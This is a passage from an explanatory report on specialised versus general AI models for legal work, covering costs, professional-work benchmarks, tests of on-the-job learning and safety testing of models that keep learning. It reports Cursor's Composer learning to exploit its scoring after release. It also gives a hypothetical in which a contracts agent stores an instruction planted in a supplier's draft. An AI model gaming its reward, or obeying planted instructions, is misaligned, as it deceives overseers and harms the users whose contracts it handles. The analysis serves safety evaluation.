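The time to break even matters because base models go out of date. Hron told LawNext that his team had changed its open-source base model close to half a dozen times, or about once every four or five months over two years. The first project would not break even before the next change at either saving. Retraining could, if the saving stayed near $2. If suppliers of general models cut their prices, the saving would shrink and even retraining might not pay.

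Chen and colleagues describe another way that specialised training can save money. They had Qwen answer each question three times and combine the answers in a fourth pass, which raised its average on four groups of tests to 71.2. Thomson scored 71.9 in a single pass. A company using Qwen this way would pay about four times as much for every answer, whereas Thomson Reuters paid only once to train Thomson.

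A company's own model can bring returns beyond savings on tokens. 新智元 argues that having its own model lets Harvey bargain harder with its suppliers over prices. The same article quotes a Harvey co-founder who sees those suppliers as future competitors, since both OpenAI and Anthropic have moved into legal work. A company might reasonably pay for that protection even if the model never broke even on tokens.

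A contracts department operates far below this scale. If it reviewed 1,000 contracts a year and used a million tokens on each, a saving of $2 per million tokens would come to $2,000 a year, and the department would need 225 years to recover the cost of Thomson's final training run. It could still benefit from a specialised model, but only by renting one from a supplier that had spread the cost over many customers.

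### Giving each model part of the work

Companies that have their own models mostly use them for some tasks and rent general models for the rest. In 2024, Thomson Reuters was already dividing CoCounsel's work between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Its own model, Thomson, is now the default for a CoCounsel feature called Tabular Analysis, which pulls the same facts from large sets of documents, such as all the contracts of a company being acquired. Customers' administrators can switch the feature to another model. Thomson outscored all seven rivals at processing legal documents, its strongest area in the company's own tests, so the company chose it for this work. Hron expects Thomson's share of the work to grow.

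Specialised models suit tasks that are very numerous and similar, with results that somebody can check. These conditions also make it easier to break even, because each saving repeats thousands of times. Lorica gives other examples. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, took a Llama model with only 8 billion weights, continued its pre-training on billions of tokens about cybersecurity, and uses it in its security products. The discussion site Reddit specialised Amazon's Nova for moderation, and reports that it now misses fewer threats and uses one model to do the work of several.

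A contracts department might use a specialised model to list the liability cap and renewal date in each of 5,000 old agreements, where a small saving on each adds up. A general model would suit a supplier's unusual draft, because the work needs good judgement and the cost of tokens for one document hardly matters. The department would still need to test both models on its own documents to know when to switch from one to the other.

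### How long a specialised model keeps its lead

The early record suggests that general models overtake specialised ones within a year or two. GPT-4 was ahead of BloombergGPT from the start, and it beat Med-PaLM 2 in the year Google introduced that model. On this view, Thomson and Tenet will soon fall behind too, and money spent on specialising a model buys only a few months of better results. The money would be better spent on databases, tools and instructions, which, like Microsoft's procedures, will work with the next general model.

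Thomson Reuters' developers disagree, because open base models have made it cheaper to keep up. Bloomberg trained its model from scratch, so it would have had to pay for most of that training again to catch GPT-4. Thomson Reuters can download a better base model for free and rerun its own training on it. Chen and colleagues call this process a "model factory" and think it matters more than any one model it produces.

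Thomson's developers judge Qwen3.5 to be broadly comparable with the best models of November 2025, and say that Thomson overtook several models from as late as June 2026 on a wide range of tasks. By that account, their training made up for as much as seven months of progress elsewhere. But Thomson reached customers in August, nine months after November, so the training had closed most of the gap rather than all of it. By October, Epoch AI was already testing Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on its board game, and neither was in Thomson's comparison.

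Specialised models can therefore keep up if their owners retrain often and the open models they start from stay close to the best closed ones. GLM 5.2's score in law suggests that open models are close. It also suggests that not retraining is risky, because a company that kept Thomson for another year could find that its customers got better results from a free general model. Retraining from a model like GLM 5.2 would presumably restore the lead, but nobody will know how large that lead would be until Thomson Reuters or somebody else has done it.

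The cost also depends on companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot, which published the weights that Thomson and Tenet started from but could stop releasing new ones. Chen and colleagues reply that a company can build its next model on its own last one, so it depends less on the original over time. That protects the legal knowledge it has added, but the company would itself have to pay, as Bloomberg did, for the general improvement that each new open model has brought.

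## Measuring first-day performance and measuring learning

Thomson Reuters designed many of the tests behind Thomson's scores, so a company choosing a model would also want evidence from elsewhere. The best-known tests of professional work come from OpenAI, from the Center for AI Safety with the data company Scale AI, from Mercor, and from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Nearly all measure first-day performance, meaning that an agent gets one attempt at an assignment it has never seen.

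### Four tests of professional work

OpenAI built *GDPval* to cover a broad sample of office work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP and, within each, the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on the kind of work they do, each with a request and usually some files. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours. Other members of the same occupation grade the results by ranking unlabelled work from models and people, and each comparison takes them more than an hour.

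*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, largely from the freelance platform Upwork, that freelancers had mostly already done for paying clients. Each project includes a brief, input files and the freelancer's finished work. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633. One public example is a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations. Trained evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

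Mercor's APEX tests cover highly paid professions. An early test had 400 cases for bankers, consultants, lawyers and family doctors, and GPT-5 had the top score of 67.0 per cent (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025, *The AI Productivity Index*). The newer version, APEX-Agents, places the agent in a simulated office. Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent five to ten days acting out each of 33 projects, with one member playing the customer (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026, *APEX-Agents*). This produced an average of 166 files per project, including emails and spreadsheets, and the teams then wrote 480 tasks that depend on those files. The agent gets a single prompt, and another model checks whether its answer meets every requirement for the task, of which there are about four.

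FrontierCode measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept an agent's change. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects each spent over 40 hours on every task they wrote. They listed the faults that would make them reject a change, and a change with any of these faults scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets, as checked by automated tests and model graders. The current version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), draws on more projects and requires larger changes.

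| Test | What the agent gets | Who grades | Top score when published | Later top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A full request and the files it needs | Professionals in the same occupation | 47.6%, Claude Opus 4.1, autumn 2025 | 74%, GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief and input files | Trained evaluators | 2.5%, Manus, October 2025 | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5, July 2026 |
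| APEX-Agents | One prompt and a project's files | A model, using experts' requirements | 24.0%, Gemini 3 Flash, January 2026 | 30%, Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | A short request, the code and the project's guidelines | Tests and models, using maintainers' criteria | 45.5%, Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026 | 49.1%, Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 |

The February scores come from Brand and Burnham's review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us* (2026), and the last FrontierCode score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

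The percentages measure different things. GDPval's 74 per cent is the share of tasks on which graders found the model's work as good as a professional's or better, whereas FrontierCode's 49.1 per cent is an average mark. Some of the percentages are also old for such a fast-moving field. OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article by EconoTimes. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 1,861 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's own version of GDPval, more than 100 points above Fable 5. That version compares models only with each other, not with human work, so the scores don't show how close either model is to a professional.

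The Remote Labor Index shows the fastest rise. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8 per cent for Fable 5, or about 38 of the 240 projects. (Clark's (2026) newsletter, *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1.) The newer agents also had better supporting software, so better models explain only part of the rise. The remaining failures may have little to do with missing company knowledge. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that 45.6 per cent of the early failures involved poor quality, such as childlike drawings, and 35.7 per cent involved incomplete work, such as truncated videos. A model that can't animate earbuds lacks a professional skill, whichever company it works for.

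### What a full brief leaves out

Patwardhan and colleagues put the full context of each GDPval task in the prompt. They left out work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. In a harder version, they cut the prompts to 42 per cent of their original length by removing details such as where to find the data and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Newer models may well do better, but the experiment shows that part of a GDPval score depends on how carefully somebody wrote the prompt.

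APEX-Agents is more like an office, because the agent has to find the right document among duplicates and unrelated projects. But Vidgen and colleagues gave each set of files everything the tasks require, so no task depends on something that only one person knows, whereas the contracts lawyer needs to know what the finance director will accept. Their survey of 227 professionals found that core tasks took up only 47 per cent of working time, with the rest going to activities such as meetings, messages, administration and learning.

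Brand and Burnham note that GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents all allow only one attempt from a fixed prompt, with no connection to a company's wider policies or strategy. This is more realistic for the Remote Labor Index than for the other two, because freelancers often work in much the same way. Brand and Burnham expect that if models score highly, people will delegate more tasks and spend more of their time planning and checking, as programmers already do.

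The time spent checking can be estimated from GDPval. If a model takes M minutes, a professional takes R minutes to review its work and H minutes to do the task alone, and the model succeeds on a share w of tasks, the average time per task is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

A professional needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and succeeded 39 per cent of the time. Including review and the professional's time to redo failed attempts, the average total was about 360 minutes, 11 per cent less than without the model. With a success rate of 74 per cent and the same reviewing time, the total would fall to about 219 minutes, half of it spent on review. A model with an excellent score on GDPval could therefore still need far more supervision than a competent employee.

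APEX-Agents gives another reason for checking. GPT-5.2 passed 23.0 per cent of tasks on an average attempt and 40.0 per cent at least once in eight attempts, but only 11.0 per cent in all eight. An employer who saw the model pass a task once couldn't tell whether it could do the task reliably or had been lucky.

FrontierCode is a partial exception, because its requests are deliberately short and its graders check for things the request didn't mention. In one task, the agent had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The program behaved correctly, but the change failed the maintainer's criteria because a later edit to the new function could separate the two parts of the message. A good contributor would be expected to foresee this from the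 existing code.

This is closer to the judgement a new employee needs, though the agent can still work out what the maintainer wants by reading the project. It can't submit a change, read the maintainer's objections and do better on the next one, which is how most contributors learn a project's conventions. Writing down what an experienced person would accept can also take a lot of work, as the maintainers spent 40 hours per task.

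### What a test of learning would record

To measure learning, a tester would give an agent a long series of similar assignments, scoring each one and returning corrections before the next. The order would need to change on each run, so that later assignments weren't simply easier. A second copy of the agent would do the same series with its memory wiped before every assignment. The difference between the two copies' scores would measure how much the agent had learned.

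The tester would also record the resources the corrections required, especially the time of the person giving them. An agent that reaches a high standard after a lawyer has spent 40 hours explaining her decisions is worth less than one that reaches it after four. The tester would then bring the agent back a month later, after it had done other work, to see how much of what it learned it had kept. This test should include a few ordinary tasks from other fields, because an agent that learns by changing its weights may have lost older abilities.

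Goldfeder and colleagues would judge a system by how fast it learns, but a buyer also needs to know where it starts and where it levels off. A model that reached its limit of 65 per cent after five drafts would have learned quickly, but it would still be worse than one that scored 70 per cent on its first day.

### Two invented models over six months

Suppose the contracts department tries two models, and the score is the percentage of drafts that the lawyer accepts without changes. Model A has had excellent training and learns nothing afterwards, so it stays at 70 per cent. Model B starts at 55 per cent, and after n drafts with corrections its score is

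B(n) = 85 − 30 × e^(−n/20)

The 85 is the level B approaches, the 30 is how far below that level B starts, and the 20 sets how quickly B closes that gap. B catches up with A when 30 × e^(−n/20) = 15, which gives n = 20 × ln 2, or about 14 drafts.

B has by then produced fewer acceptable drafts in total, so it still has ground to recover. Adding up the difference along the curve gives B's total lead after N drafts, in percentage points:

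15N − 600 × (1 − e^(−N/20))

This is negative at first and returns to zero at about N = 32. At one draft per working day, six months is about 125 drafts.

| Drafts done | A's score | B's score | A's accepted drafts so far | B's accepted drafts so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 55.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 70.0% | 70.1% | 9.8 | 8.9 |
| 32 | 70.0% | 78.9% | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 60 | 70.0% | 83.5% | 42.0 | 45.3 |
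| 125 | 70.0% | 84.9% | 87.5 | 100.3 |

A would score 15 points higher than B on a test of first-day performance, but B is the better choice for anyone who needs the work done for six months. Even in a trial of 20 drafts, A would score higher, because B would average only 66 per cent. For a single deal with ten contracts to review, A is the better choice.

The time the lawyer spends explaining her corrections can change the result. Suppose she needs two hours to redo a draft that she rejects. Over six months, B's 12.8 extra accepted drafts save her about 25 hours. If she spends ten minutes a draft explaining her corrections, that takes 21 of those hours. At more than about 12 minutes a draft, A would be the better choice, even though it never improves. If B kept what it had learned, she would do better to stop explaining after 60 drafts. She would then spend ten hours on explanations, and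 B's extra accepted drafts would still save her about 24.

Whether B stays ahead of A then depends on how much of its gain it keeps. After 60 drafts, B has gained 28.5 points and is 13.5 ahead of A. If it forgot more than about 47 per cent of that gain during a month on other work, it would return with a lower score than A. Neither a first-day test nor the learning curve would show how much B forgets.

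A's supplier would probably also release a better model within those six months. If that model started at 80 per cent, it would be only five points below B's highest possible score, without needing any corrections. B is worth choosing only if its advantage from experience lasts longer than the time between releases, or if what it learns carries over to its own successor.

### Benchmarks that repeat the work

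Together, the benchmarks of 2026 have most of the parts of such a test. Asawa and colleagues' *Continual Learning Bench* includes a copy without experience and the cost of each run, *Continual Learning Exam* includes feedback on failures, and Epoch AI's board game repeats the same work. Epoch AI also compares ten-game runs with two-game runs to allow for luck, since a system that plays more often has more chances of a good score.

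But the published scores measure improvement during one run and leave out what the agent would remember after a month on other work. *Continual Learning Bench* reports only the cost of running the models, because its tests supply the feedback automatically. A company would also have to pay a lawyer to give feedback, and her corrections would be less consistent than a program's.

The software around the model can also change the result. EconoTimes reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 with the test's standard software and 99.9 per cent with a different connection to the model. An employer would therefore need to test the whole system it intended to use, including the program that manages the model's notes.

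Nobody has published a test that follows an agent through six months in one real job. The model would be out of date by the end of such a test. A shorter version could use a department's archive. The tester would give an agent the supplier drafts from one past year in order, show it the lawyer's actual changes after each attempt, and then test it on the following year's drafts. This would take days instead of months, but the agent would see only what she had changed and couldn't ask her why.

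### Tests that nobody else can see

The archive would be a private test of the kind Nadella recommends. Its advantage is that laboratories can't train on it. Mercor has published all 480 APEX-Agents tasks with their answers, so a future model may have been trained on them. OpenAI released 220 of GDPval's tasks, and Mazeika and colleagues released ten projects and withheld 230.

A small department will have trouble getting a precise result. Vidgen and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on 480 tasks and could say that its true score was probably between 20.7 and 27.3 per cent. With 50 old drafts and a model that passes 70 per cent of them, the margin is about 13 points either way. The department could easily spot a bad model, but it couldn't reliably choose between models that scored 70 and 78 per cent.

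Private results are also hard to compare. One company may report that its model passes 80 per cent of its contract tests and another may report 60, but the difference could come entirely from the drafts they chose. Results would be easier to compare if both companies also tested the same well-known general model. Suppose that model scored 78 per cent on the first company's test and 40 on the second's. The first company's own model would reduce the failure rate only from 22 per cent to 20, while the second's would reduce it from 60 to 40. The second company's model would therefore probably be the more useful specialised model, despite its lower score. This comparison assumes that the general model was tested with the same files and tools as the companies' own models.

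A company that sells a model can also run the benchmark used to test it, as Cognition does with FrontierCode 1.1. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reported that its new coding model, SWE-2, had scored 50.0 per cent on the benchmark, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 and at a much lower price. Cognition doesn't plan to publish the tasks, although it offers to test other companies' models. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists the same results but takes them from Cognition's leaderboard, so it isn't independent confirmation.

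In October, Cognition published scores for eight models on both versions of the test, and SWE-2 fell from third place on version 1.1 to sixth on 2.0. The drop seems to come from Kimi K3, the model Cognition trained further to build SWE-2, which performed badly on the larger tasks in 2.0. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one, so the further training helped about equally on both, which suggests Cognition had not tailored it to the old version. Outsiders can work this out only because Cognition reported the unflattering result and tested the base model too. Buyers could not make the same check if a company kept its tests private and published only its best scores.

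### Safety checks on a model that changes

Before releasing a model, a laboratory tests whether it will help with dangerous requests, deceive its users or take harmful actions. The results apply to the version tested. Testing can't cover every situation, but if the weights then stay fixed, every copy in use has the same weights as the tested version, and a fault found in one copy probably exists in all of them.

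Notes and memories can change how an agent behaves after testing, even when the model's weights stay fixed. A contracts agent may pass its tests with an empty memory and later store an instruction from a supplier's draft to accept the supplier's liability terms without comment. The agent then reads that instruction before every new draft. The company can at least search the notes for such instructions and delete them, and a laboratory can test the model with a sample of misleading notes before release.

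Changing the weights makes the problem harder, because nobody can read what an update has added. After release, Cursor's Composer learned to exploit its scoring, which Cursor noticed because it was monitoring how often the model edited code. Small changes can also accumulate across updates. A coding model that changes every five hours goes through nearly 900 versions in six months. Suppose each update raises the rate of some harmful behaviour by a hundredth of a percentage point, and the safety test can detect only a change of a whole point. The test would find no difference between one version and the next, yet over the six months the rate would rise by almost nine points. A developer should therefore compare each new version with the one that originally passed, as well as with its predecessor.

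If each customer had separate weights, a supplier with 10,000 customers and weekly updates would produce more than half a million versions a year. Specialists couldn't examine each one, so the supplier would have to rely on automatic tests and also test the learning procedure itself. It could test the procedure by exposing trial copies to the kinds of experience that real copies might have, including attempts to teach them something harmful, and then repeating the safety tests.

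Laboratories' frameworks deal mostly with distinct releases, but they allow for later changes. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a new full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, which could mean four times as much effective computing or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. A model that learned daily could change a lot in six months. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 also covers significant changes in how an existing model is deployed, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, if they make the earlier safety report unreliable.

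Government testers also work on particular versions. In 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They had limited time and called their findings preliminary. The EU's AI Act, adopted the same year, deals with learning more directly. It lets the provider of a high-risk system that keeps learning describe the expected changes in the system's first assessment, and changes within that description don't require a new assessment. This works if the provider can predict what the system will learn, which is easier for a program that adjusts a numerical threshold than for an agent that learns from whatever its users tell it.

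Amodei has suggested the simpler solution of leaving out learning on the job. In a February 2026 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, he said that fixed weights have made alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) easier, because a deployed agent meets many situations but is always "the same agent". He said learning on the job would bring new alignment problems. He doubted that it was necessary, though he said nobody knew yet, and wondered whether doing without it might be one way to make AI systems safe. He thought an international agreement to avoid one path of development might have a better chance than an agreement to stop development altogether, though he remained sceptical.

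The suggestion suits Anthropic, which sells models with fixed weights, but that doesn't make it wrong. The parties to such an agreement would have to decide what counts as learning on the job. A rule against any change to the weights after release would stop Cursor's updates, while a rule that allowed new releases would have to set how often a laboratory could make them. A minimum interval between versions, with full safety tests before each one, might be easier to enforce than a ban on a particular training method.

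Such a rule would affect some employers more than others. A contracts department whose model learned mainly by keeping notes on the finance director's limits could carry on as before, because the model's weights would never change. Employers would lose more in jobs where the useful lessons are hard to write down, such as how to tell when a negotiation is about to fail. An outside tester would also find it hardest to see what a model had learned in those jobs.
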